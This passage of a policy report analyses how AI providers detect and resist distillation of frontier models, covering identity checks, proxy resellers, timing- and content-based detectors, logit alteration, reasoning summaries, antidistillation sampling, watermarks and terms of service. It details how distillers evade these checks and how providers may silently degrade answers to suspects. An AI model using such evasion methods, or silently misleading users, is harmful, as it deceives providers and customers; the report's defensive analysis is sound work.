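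So a member state that wants ordinary public use needs a quota large enough to hide a distillation campaign. The national quota is still worth having, because it rules out the largest campaigns and helps the project plan how much computing to provide. To limit smaller campaigns, the project has to divide the quota into allowances for people, companies and public bodies. If no individual could make more than 100 requests a day, a campaign of Alibaba's size would need the full allowances of about 16,400 people. Companies that use agents would need larger allowances, which the project could grant after checking who they are.

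### Checking who holds an account

A usage limit for each person works only if one person can't hold many accounts, so the provider has to tie accounts to real people and companies. Qian writes that Anthropic asks new customers for a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. In April 2026, Anthropic also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It does not accept photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs or student cards. Anthropic says users it bans after verification can appeal through a form.

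Anthropic does not check everyone this way. The September report says that it can demand identification when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail the check. In February, Anthropic tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it called the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

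Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, argue that AI companies should verify API customers much as banks do, particularly those with high-volume or enterprise access. Limiting checks to these customers would spare most of the public from verification, but it would miss a campaign whose accounts each make 26 requests a day. To catch such a campaign, the provider would have to check small accounts too, at least when they show other signs of being connected.

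Companies need a different check, because one business can own many others. If every legal entity has its own quota, a group with fifty subsidiaries has fifty quotas. Companies from barred countries had been reaching Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Anthropic now refuses any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. A project could also use ownership to set quotas, giving companies with a common owner a single shared quota. It would need reliable ownership records, and it would still miss shell companies that hide their owners and firms controlled through a minority stake or a private agreement.

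Qian thinks determined users will get past any of these checks. She writes that fraudsters can produce convincing false documents and video, and that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete checks in person. She compares this with a black market in iris scans for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, where a scan cost less than $30. At that price, 25,000 verified identities would cost less than $750,000, while the answers in Alibaba's three-month campaign would have cost between $8 million and $94 million at list price. The comparison is rough, because the checks differ and a distiller must replace each account that the provider bans. Still, it suggests identity checks make a campaign more expensive but leave it affordable.

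Some accounts pass every identity check because they belong to real customers. Anthropic says that proxy services often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies. The name, payment card and address on these accounts are all genuine, so only a change in how the account is used can reveal the theft.

A more basic problem for a joint project is that the state it is checking also issues the passports. A government that wanted 16,400 extra accounts could print the documents itself. The project could send its own staff to visit a random sample of account holders. If 1.6% of the accounts were false, a sample of 300 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. But one false account might be ordinary fraud, and a visit would not reveal that a real citizen had lent an account to a laboratory. The project would therefore need a larger sample and the right to question people inside the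 member state, which many governments would resist.

### Buying access or transcripts from someone else

Proxy services undermine all of these limits, because the provider sees the reseller's accounts and network addresses instead of the customer's. Qian describes a supply chain in China in which most businesses do only one or two jobs. Some register or acquire accounts, others get them past the provider's checks, and the proxy service forwards the requests and collects payment. Its customers are individual programmers, companies and smaller resellers. When a provider closes one service, someone can start another with the same suppliers and customers.

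She also argues that the White House and Anthropic misunderstand this market by describing it mainly as a tool of a few laboratories. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists use proxy services because they can't buy Claude openly or because the services are cheaper, in some cases charging a tenth of the official price. If she is right, traffic from a proxy service is not in itself evidence of distillation. The ordinary customers also make distillers harder to detect, and their payments keep the services in business.

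Customers who pay the low price may not get the model they were promised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of third-party services that claim to provide access to official models ("shadow APIs"), reports evidence that some of them supplied different models from the ones they advertised. Qian cites researchers in Germany who found that what proxies sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% through the official service.

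A proxy service can also keep a copy of everything that passes through it. Records of programming jobs are especially useful for training because they contain real problems, the model's steps and often signs of whether the solution worked. A laboratory can buy these records without sending any requests to the provider, so even a perfectly enforced limit on its own accounts wouldn't reduce what it gets.

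The size of this market is unclear. When Qian wrote, developers in China claimed that some services made their real profit from these records, but nobody had verified that services were systematically collecting and selling them. She found collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, with no clear source, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In its September report, Anthropic then accused SenseTime of buying transcripts and MiniMax of running a proxy service to collect them. These accusations make the trade more plausible, but they come from one company, which did not say how much data was involved.

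A developer that buys transcripts can't choose the questions, and some of the answers may have come from a cheaper model that the reseller substituted. The developer can test programs in the transcripts before training on them, but a medical opinion would be harder to check.

In a joint project, the proxy could be the member's own government. If a ministry ran the national website through which the public reached the model, it could store all 20 million daily exchanges. Over 92 days that would come to 1.84 billion, twelve times Alibaba's total, even if every request came from a real citizen and stayed within the quota. To prevent this, the project would have to serve users directly, over connections the ministry could not read. Otherwise the project could infer very little from request counts about how much training data the member had.

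### Recognising accounts that work together

Because a single account in a campaign can look ordinary, providers search for what many accounts have in common. A repeated prompt is the easiest sign to find. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's pipeline added the same fixed instruction to every request, and a provider that finds it can search for every other account that sends it. Shared payment methods can also connect accounts, as they did in DeepSeek's case.

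Another sign is use out of proportion to the subscription. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend looking for new accounts with maximum usage from the start, and for traffic on the scale of a large business. A personal subscription in use day and night is probably being used by several people or an automated pipeline. But a programmer who leaves agents running overnight produces a similar record, so this sign is better for choosing which accounts to investigate than for deciding which to ban.

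Timing can connect accounts whose prompts have nothing in common. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, starts from the fact that a campaign usually has fewer workers, meaning programs that send requests, than accounts. Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts, and each waits three seconds for an answer and then pauses for one second. On average six accounts are busy. Whenever one worker is using an account, that worker cannot be using another, so the accounts take turns. Khilar measures this with the ratio

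R = Var(N) / Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the number of requests account i has in progress and N is the total for the group. For unrelated accounts R is about 1. In the example each worker is busy three quarters of the time, so the total has a variance of 8 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.5. Each account is busy 15% of the time, which gives the 40 accounts a combined variance of 40 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 5.1. R is therefore about 0.29, and the low value suggests that a few workers are behind all 40 accounts.

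Comparing accounts' timing works best when the provider has already identified part of a campaign. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar ranked the other accounts by how closely their timing matched. For several kinds of campaign, within 20 minutes, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated one 92 to 100% of the time. The tests included traffic from a real service with between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts.

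The provider can also test a suspected link by experiment. It delays the end of some answers, chosen at random, by a fraction of a second. If requests on a different account then start late after those answers but not after others, the same program is probably using both accounts. But a legitimate company that spreads one queue of work over several accounts would produce the same result, so the provider needs other evidence to show that anyone is distilling.

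A campaign can avoid the timing test by changing how it divides its work, and it loses no output by doing so when limits on each account are loose. Khilar found that a campaign with few workers kept only 55 to 61% of its normal output when it did this under tight limits. Tight limits therefore force a distiller to choose between working quickly and staying hidden, which is a better reason to set them than the number of requests they block.

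### Published error rates

Providers publish few figures on how well their detection works. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. Anthropic's classifiers, which are trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning, wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate traffic.

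Fast bans could make distillation much harder to sustain. At the pace Alibaba's accounts ran during its peak, an account that lasted two hours would send about 71 requests. To keep up 3 million requests a day, Alibaba would need about 42,000 new accounts daily, or it would have to run each account much faster and attract attention. This assumes that the provider catches nearly every account within two hours, which Anthropic does not claim to do.

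A reduction of 90 to 99% would still have left Alibaba with between 1.5 and 15 million of its 151 million exchanges. The 24,000 programming trajectories required only 1.4 to 3.1 million exchanges. The true reduction may also be smaller than reported if Anthropic measured it on campaigns it had identified, since it can't count harvesting it never noticed.

In the hypothetical country with 20 million requests a day, a classifier with a 0.1% false alarm rate would block 20,000 legitimate requests daily. Suppose it also blocks 90% of distillation requests, an invented figure. During a campaign the size of Alibaba's, nearly 99% of the blocked requests would come from the distiller. During the small programming campaign, with 15,000 to 34,000 requests a day, only 40 to 60% would. A project could reasonably refuse a request on those odds, but a single blocked request would not be enough evidence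 to accuse a member state of distillation.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) also reports error rates for detectors that use only the content of prompts. Khilar added groups of 50 simulated distilling accounts to real chatbot conversations and tested the detectors on 17 weeks of data not used to design them. The detectors caught campaigns built from a dataset of mathematics problems in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none.

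These results are much more favourable than a real provider could expect. Distillers made up 14 to 50% of the accounts, whereas 50 distillers among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. When distillers were 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. The three main detectors also raised false alarms in 87 to 100% of weeks when ten accounts ran a standard mathematics test, as a customer comparing models might.

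Detection has a mathematical limit. If some honest group behaves exactly as the campaign does in a fraction π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, then no detector can catch the campaign more than α/π of the time. If π is 10% and α is 1%, the provider can detect the campaign in at most one week in ten. Requests relayed from real users are the hardest to detect because they may be indistinguishable from ordinary requests. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important open experiment.

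Monitoring can still reduce what a distiller gains by forcing it to use less suitable prompts. In Khilar's tests, a very small student gained 10.4 percentage points on a mathematics test from an easily detected campaign, and at most 4.4 from one that evaded every detector. That result comes from one student and one test, and a student that already had the skill gained as much from the disguised prompts as from the obvious ones. The chatbot companies that Anthropic accuses would also have plenty of suitable prompts, because their own customers write them.

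A project should also keep a record of traffic from before it admits a new member. Detectors usually learn what is normal from recent weeks of traffic, and Khilar found that they could come to treat a slowly growing campaign as normal. If a member had been distilling since it joined, a project with only recent records would have nothing to compare that member's traffic with.

### What monitoring costs honest users

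许 reports that Anthropic imposes tighter limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, and that since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. Probing the defences therefore costs money, but honest customers also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake.

Refusing distillers also costs the provider revenue. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic. At Claude Opus 4.6 prices, a trillion tokens would cost $5 million as input or $25 million as output. A company short of money might look less carefully for distillers. A government-funded project would have less commercial reason to do so, but it might avoid investigating a member whose support it needed.

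Privacy is a harder problem, because the provider has to process what all its customers write to recognise repeated prompts, and identity checks involve collecting passports and photographs of faces. Anthropic has an outside company, Persona, hold the documents and selfies, and limits by contract what its fraud-prevention partners may do with them. This keeps the documents and selfies off Anthropic's own systems, but Persona still has to store them securely.

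Some business customers buy a service with zero data retention, in which the provider agrees not to keep their requests and answers. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't look back months later for a pattern. Anthropic reports that users linked to hostile states abused such services for biological research, and argues that providers need to keep some data to detect misuse. An outer member's hospitals, courts and defence ministry would have good reasons to refuse to let a provider keep their data.

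One compromise would be to keep only the account behind each request, the time the request arrived and the time its answer finished, which is all that Khilar's timing test requires. These records could still expose private information, because the length and timing of an answer can reveal something about its content. The test also would not show whether linked accounts belonged to a distiller or to a hospital's computing department, so the project could ask the member to explain them before asking to read any requests or answers.

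### Sharing warnings between providers

A distiller that meets resistance can move to another model. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff switched from Fable to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Campaigns also reach the same model through different businesses. The routes listed by the NSA, CISA and FBI are the provider's own API, cloud companies that host the model, and aggregators that offer many models through one connection and automatically obscure who the user is. A quota that counts only direct requests misses those sent through cloud companies and aggregators, and each business sees only part of a campaign.

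The agencies therefore recommend that providers, cloud companies and aggregators compare their observations. Anthropic has said since February that it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator might be a network address, a payment pattern or the wording of a repeated prompt. One confirmed account can then help several companies find others. This fits Khilar's finding that detection works much better when it starts with a few known accounts than with none.

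American competition law has made companies cautious about this, because competitors that exchange information about customers and then refuse the same customers can look like a cartel. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written in spring 2026, cites a Bloomberg report that sharing through the Frontier Model Forum remained limited because members were unsure what the law allowed. It argues that courts would probably accept a narrow exchange of security information, but that company lawyers will restrict sharing without clear guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress added legal protection a year later. The article recommends the same two steps for distillation.

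An international project would face a different difficulty, because its indicators could include records of other countries' citizens and ministries. An outer member might see sharing these records with an American company as surveillance, but if the project didn't share them, a distiller it had caught could continue on a commercial model. The members would have to agree in advance which records the project may share and with whom, and how a person or company on the list can challenge a mistake.

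## Limiting what each answer reveals

A distiller who gets past the account checks still has to learn from the answers, so a provider can try to make each answer less useful for training. But customers and distillers receive the same text. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that leaving steps out of a proof would hinder a company that wanted to train on it, but would also make the proof less useful to a researcher.

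Some measures avoid this problem by withholding things that few customers need. Others change the text of the answer, and in the most drastic, the provider deliberately gives worse answers to customers it suspects of distillation.

### Withholding or altering token probabilities

The mildest measure is to return text without token probabilities. APIs widely offered these probabilities in their early years, but many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, according to Libon and colleagues.

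A provider that wants to keep offering probabilities could alter them instead. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, start by measuring how much a model's logits reveal beyond the correct next token. Let X be the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the logits. The conditional mutual information is

I(X; Z | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | Z, Y)

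where H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain someone is about the text if they know only the correct next token. The second is how uncertain they remain after also seeing the logits.

Suppose two equally likely queries both continue with "car". The logits for car, truck and carrot are 8, 4 and 0 for the first query, and 8, 0 and 4 for the second. Someone who knows only that the answer was "car" has one bit of uncertainty about which query it was. Seeing the logits removes that uncertainty, so the conditional mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the provider returned 8, 2 and 2 for both queries, the logits would remove none of the uncertainty, and the conditional mutual information would be 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The customer would still get "car", but a student model could no longer learn which query had more to do with trucks.

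Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a real language model, so Fang and colleagues approach it indirectly. They train a matrix M that turns the logits Z into altered logits Z′ = MZ, and they choose M to minimise

L = L_CE + λ · cos(g, g′)

The first term is small when the altered logits still favour the correct token. In the second, g is the change a stand-in student would make to its weights after seeing the original logits, and g′ is the change it would make after seeing the altered ones. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The number λ sets how much the second term counts. In one run, training brought the cosine down to about −0.2, so the altered logits pushed the student slightly away from the direction in which the original logits would have moved it.

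On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, altering the logits of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher lowered its accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4%. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 50.8% with the original logits, 44.0% with the altered ones, and 49.4% with none, so the altered logits were worse than no logits. But a distiller who ran the same comparison would ignore the altered logits, and would score only 1.4 points lower than with the originals.

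The theory is also weaker than it looks, because Fang and colleagues prove only that multiplying the logits by a matrix can't increase the conditional mutual information. The multiplication may not reduce it either. Matrices of the kind they train can almost always be inverted, so the original logits are still recoverable in principle. The method therefore protects the model mainly by misdirecting the usual training procedure. A joint project would do better to withhold the probabilities altogether.

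### Summarising and encrypting the reasoning

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also hide the full reasoning trace and show customers a summary, but leave the final answer unchanged. Customers lose some ability to check how the model reached its answer, but they gain a little protection, because summaries can leave out passwords and other secrets that a model sometimes repeats in its raw reasoning, as Javaheri and colleagues note.

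Hiding the trace creates a problem in long conversations, where the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue. Anthropic's API therefore sends the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. Anthropic tightened this arrangement with Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 1 September 2026). Under a rule called preserved thinking, the API checks that each block comes back with the same standing instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the block removed instead, in which case the model answers without its earlier reasoning.

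Anthropic says distillers commonly make such changes, but honest developers make them too, for example by shortening old messages to save tokens or adding a tool halfway through a job. Anthropic's September report describes the rule as applying to new API accounts. According to its documentation, Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, keep the earlier context intact automatically, but customers who write their own software must do this themselves. Anthropic also warns that earlier Claude models can't read Fable 5.1's blocks, which makes it harder to pass an unfinished job to a cheaper model. Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, does not run the check.

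Anthropic reports that distillers have circumvented some deployed measures. Even perfect encryption of the reasoning would leave them the summary and the final answer, and Javaheri and colleagues tested how much a student model can learn from those. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini Flash model as teachers, they reconstructed approximate reasoning from what the APIs normally return. They trained a small student on the reconstructions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. For the Claude and GPT models, they also had the full reasoning traces for comparison. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructions did about as well as students trained on the full traces.

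In a version of the experiment with open models, the student trained on full traces was ahead immediately after fine-tuning, but its lead disappeared after reinforcement learning. According to Javaheri and colleagues, earlier tests of these defences had all stopped after fine-tuning. The OpenAI test in which students learned more from exact traces than from summaries may therefore be a poor guide to how well a company's finished model would perform.

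Part of the explanation for this result is that reinforcement learning teaches a student nothing about a problem until at least one of its attempts succeeds. The traces only have to make occasional successes likely enough for reinforcement learning to start working. A student that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. If imperfect traces raise its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 34%, and reinforcement learning can then make the success reliable.

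These student models had at most 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result might not hold for a large company's models. Still, summaries will probably make distillation take more work without preventing it.

### Rewriting the steps

A provider that wants to show the reasoning could have another model rewrite it first. Whether this hinders a student model depends on what the rewriting changes. Jiang tested nine settings of output defences with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and 10,000 training prompts. The table gives five of the results. The teacher's scores, calculated from the percentage losses Jiang reports, indicate the quality of answers an honest customer would receive under each defence.

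| Change to the teacher's answers | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics | Teacher, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 78.4% | 98.8% |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 60.0% | 97.6% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 68.2% | 98.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 12.6% | 91.5% |

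Paraphrasing did not hurt the student model overall, but it broke some of the programs the teacher model wrote. Wrong answers lowered the mathematics score by 18 points for the honest customer and by about one point for the student. They also lowered the student's score in open-ended conversation from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

Removing the reasoning was the only change that had a large effect, and that result looks odd. Jiang removed the steps from answers the teacher had already written, which should have left most of the final answers correct. The teacher's fall to 12.6% suggests that the procedure also lost or garbled many of those final answers. If so, the experiment overstates how much both the student and customers would lose if a provider hid a separate trace and left the answer alone.

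Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, got much better results by instructing the rewriting model to make the traces bad for training while keeping the final answers correct. To find a good instruction, they had a language model propose several, then trained small student models on the traces each one produced. They gave the language model the resulting drops in student performance, had it propose improved instructions, and repeated the process.

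The best instruction cut student models' accuracy by up to 61%, to below 20% on two sets of mathematics problems. It also raised the accuracy of the teacher's answers, by about 3% on the easier set and 22% on the harder one. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training lowered the students' accuracy further, as did a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps.

But the teacher improved because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter about 120 billion. A frontier provider has no model 17 times larger than the one it sells, and if it did, distillers would want that one. The provider would also have to pay to generate every trace twice.

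Accuracy also doesn't fully measure what the customer loses, because it counts only the final answer. A customer who asks for the steps may want to check them or learn from them, and this method works by making them less instructive. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that the same kind of rewriting can significantly lower the quality of the traces.

### Sampling words that teach badly

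The provider can influence each token as the model generates it, rather than rewriting a finished trace. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating how much learning each possible next token would harm a student model's performance.

The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small proxy model with weights θ. It first measures the proxy's error on a set of problems and calculates g, the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest. If the proxy took one small training step on a token y, its error would change by an amount proportional to

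g · ∇ ln p(y; θ)

where p(y; θ) is the probability the proxy gives to y. A positive value means that learning the token would make the proxy worse at the problems. Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. But the same product also gives the rate at which ln p(y) changes when the weights move in the direction g. The provider can therefore make a second copy of the proxy, shift its weights by a tiny amount ε in that direction, and compare the two copies:

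Δ(y) = [ ln p(y; θ + εg) − ln p(y; θ) ] / ε

Two runs of the small proxy then give a value for every token at once. The shifted copy is slightly worse at the problems, so Δ is high for the tokens that a worse model would be more likely to write. The provider adds this term to the teacher's own score and samples the next token from the result:

score(y) = ln p_T(y) / T + λ · Δ(y)

Here p_T is the teacher's probability, T is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher is solving a problem in which the next step is to multiply. With invented values for Δ, a temperature of 1 and λ = 0.5, the probabilities change as follows:

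| Next word | Teacher's probability | Δ | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiply | 60% | −1 | 34% |
| consider | 35% | +1 | 54% |
| divide | 5% | +2 | 13% |

The teacher now usually writes a harmless "consider" first, as intended, but it also starts with the wrong operation two and a half times as often. Raising λ would both harm the student more and cause more of these mistakes.

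Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also makes traces worse for training. They used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. Raising the temperature pushed the student below its pre-distillation accuracy only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%, while antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still at 70%. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because the provider can't choose the student.

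Later papers found that a correct final answer can follow very poor reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes reasoning traces that switch to another language in reply to an English question. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, report broken syntax and long repetitions, which undermine users' trust and help a distiller recognise and discard the damaged traces. Their alternative requires changes that harm the student model and are hard to detect.

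Antidistillation sampling also slows the model down. Allouah and colleagues propose a faster method that shifts the teacher's word choices towards those of a weaker proxy model, most strongly where the teacher is much more confident than the proxy. On grade-school mathematics problems, it took about 1.6 times the teacher's normal running time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading existing method. They also found that it produced better traces. A provider would still need over 50% more computing to generate the same answers, and its customers would probably have to pay for it.

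### Testing against distillers who adapt

Most of these results come from a student that trains on every answer unchanged. A company with engineers would first inspect the answers it had collected. Libon and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can call a defence effective without specifying the attacker. They specify two budgets for the distiller, one for requests (Q) and one for different prompts (D), and an interface profile, which covers what the API lets a customer send, what the provider does to the answer, and what comes back. Work on the distiller's own computers doesn't count towards either budget, because the provider can't limit it.

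They applied this to antidistillation sampling, using the same models as Savani and colleagues and 5,231 mathematics problems. In the original evaluation, Q equalled D, so the distiller asked each question once. Under the same budgets, simple cleaning of the collected traces raised the student above its accuracy before distillation at every antidistillation strength that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five strengths. When one extra input option was allowed, which some providers offer and Anthropic has removed from its newer models, the student recovered almost completely at all five.

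Libon and colleagues also suggest a fair way to set Q. If a defence makes answers less reliable, honest customers will ask again after a wrong one, so the provider has to allow those extra requests. Suppose a defence lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 70%. If attempts are independent, a customer will need 1.43 requests on average instead of 1.25. A distiller can make the same number without standing out. At the stronger settings, this allowance alone let the distiller recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

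In a test by Allouah and colleagues, the distiller could make no further requests and could only give more weight to the traces that would help its student most. Against the leading defences, this reweighting raised the student's accuracy by roughly 50% over what the usual tests had shown.

Reinforcement learning weakens the defence too. Javaheri and colleagues trained students with half a billion parameters on traces from antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with one trained on normal traces. They also did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so the damaged traces were still worth collecting. Only the strongest setting left a lasting disadvantage, but no customer would pay for a teacher that had lost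 86% of its performance.

Ma and colleagues' rewriting held up better against the two adaptations they tried, but their experiments focused on supervised fine-tuning. Before using it, a project would need to measure how a student performs after reinforcement learning and test the rewriting on programming and agent work as well as mathematics.

### Watermarks that survive in a student

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's answers that a student model picks up when it is trained on them. The provider can later query a suspect model and look for the pattern. The watermark doesn't have to make the answers worse for training. Most researchers use "fingerprint" to mean an identifying mark in a model itself, which helps its owner recognise an unauthorised copy. If a provider gave each customer a different watermark, each watermark would also act as a fingerprint that identifies the customer.

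Older watermarks replace certain words with synonyms or make the model slightly prefer a secret set of tokens. Ma and colleagues instead insert an unusual association between a trigger and a target into 10% of the reasoning traces. A student trained on these traces tends to produce the target when the trigger appears, and otherwise behaves normally. The table shows how often a test detected each kind of watermark in a student after 20 questions, followed by how often the same test wrongly flagged a model not trained on the teacher's answers.

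| Watermark | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Preferred tokens | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 88% / 0% |
| Hidden association | 100% / 2% | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The synonym test is useless because it flags every model. The hidden association works much better, although five questions detected it in the smaller Llama only 55% of the time. Three attempts to remove it also failed, and each made the student less accurate.

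These false-alarm rates would not satisfy a court or another government. Each comes from 100 trials, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The trials also repeated the test on the same few innocent models, but an arbitrator would want to know how often the test flags innocent models in general. A provider could improve its case by testing many unrelated models first. It could also deposit the secret association with a neutral body before the suspect model came out, so nobody could accuse the provider of searching for a coincidence afterwards.

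Even a perfect test would prove only that the model had learned from marked text. The developer might have bought that text from a proxy service, or collected it from web pages where customers had posted it, as DeepSeek says happened with OpenAI's answers. If a joint project gave each outer member its own watermark, it could tell which member's answers had reached the student model, but not whether that member's government had collected them or a citizen had sold them. A watermark would be strong evidence when combined with account records that showed a matching campaign, because it would bear on what the company trained, which providers usually can't see.

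The investigator must also be able to query the suspect model, which a government could keep secret. Showing the association to the accused member would let that member filter it out in future, so each association might be usable in only one dispute. Ma and colleagues put their associations in reasoning traces, which frontier providers mostly hide, so a provider would have to put its own in summaries or final answers and test them again there.

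### Giving suspects worse answers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that their campaigns yield less. This could spare honest customers the drawbacks of a defence that applies to everybody. It might also waste more of a distiller's time than a ban, because a banned distiller knows that it needs new accounts.

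The experiments give little reason to expect much from altering answers. In Jiang's test, wrong answers to 30% of prompts barely affected the student's performance in mathematics or programming. A distiller can also run programs against tests and discard those that fail. Altered answers would do the most damage in subjects where checking is hard, such as medicine or law, but a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also be least likely to notice them there. The agencies say that the accused companies detect countermeasures with sophisticated quality checks, which an ordinary hospital does not have.

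In the earlier example of a country with 20 million requests a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean altered answers to 20,000 honest requests each day. Coding jobs would be affected more, because one job can involve 100 requests. If false alarms occurred at random at the same rate, nearly 10% of honest jobs would include at least one altered answer, and a mistake in an early step could spoil the rest. A customer whose request is refused can appeal or use another model, but someone who gets a plausible wrong answer may act on it.

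Providers have already tried silent measures. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code, reported in March 2026, which showed that Anthropic's API silently added invented tool definitions to some sessions. These additions could contaminate a distiller's data without making the answers wrong, but customers had no way of knowing about them. Anthropic has also revised its safeguards on using Claude Fable 5 to develop frontier models, and the updated system card describes one that passes the request to an Opus model. If the provider tells the customer about the switch, this is a much more honest way to limit what a suspected distiller gets, because the customer knows which model wrote the answer.

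Even the possibility of silent alteration of answers would be a serious problem for an outer member of a joint project. The member has given up building its own frontier model in return for access to the project's, and the core members could degrade that access during an unrelated dispute while calling it a precaution against distillation. The member's ministries would have to wonder whether a faulty analysis was an ordinary error or a deliberate alteration.

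The member could test the service by putting the same questions to its own account and to a core member's. It would need about 1,700 questions per account to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 76% at the 5% significance level. But if the project altered only its answers to suspicious requests, the member would not detect the changes with ordinary test questions. Hiding the changes better from distillers also makes them harder for an honest member to rule out. If the project gave members a reliable way to check for altered answers, a member that was distilling could use it to learn that the project suspected it.

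An independent inspector with access to the project's systems could partly solve this by reviewing every rule that changes answers and every decision to apply one. Members would still have to trust the inspector and accept some secrecy. A project could instead promise never to alter answers silently, and openly refuse suspicious requests or switch them to a weaker model. On present evidence, it would lose little protection by doing so, because a capable distiller can probably recover most of what subtle changes remove.

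## Writing terms and penalties that can be enforced

A capable distiller can get around usage limits and recover most of what providers remove by altering answers, so providers also depend on rules. Their terms of service forbid customers from training competing models on the answers. A provider can close an account within hours but would struggle to win damages. Since April 2026, American officials and lawmakers have been working on penalties for foreign companies that train competing models this way despite the terms, but by mid-November Congress had not passed any of the bills. A joint project could write stronger terms because its member governments can change their own laws and admit inspectors.

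### What the providers' terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also forbid unapproved resale and helping anyone else do these things. OpenAI's services agreement, in a version from June 2025, bars customers from using its models' output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an older text, make two exceptions, for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models on output and for training classifiers that customers keep in-house. For individual users, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* ban collecting output automatically and using output to develop competing models.

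Anthropic's clause restricts what a customer may use the service for, while OpenAI's restricts what the customer may do with the answers. The table shows how both clauses apply to the ways answers can be used to develop models.

| What happens | Anthropic's commercial terms | OpenAI's Business Terms |
|---|---|---|
| A customer fine-tunes a competing model on answers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A customer has a competing model's attempts graded | Forbidden | Forbidden, though a reward model might fit the exception for classifiers |
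| A customer has a competing model's training data cleaned | Forbidden | Forbidden, because the cleaned text is output |
| A customer gets help with a competing model's training software | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, because the code is output |
| A customer sells transcripts to a competing developer | Forbidden | No clear ban |
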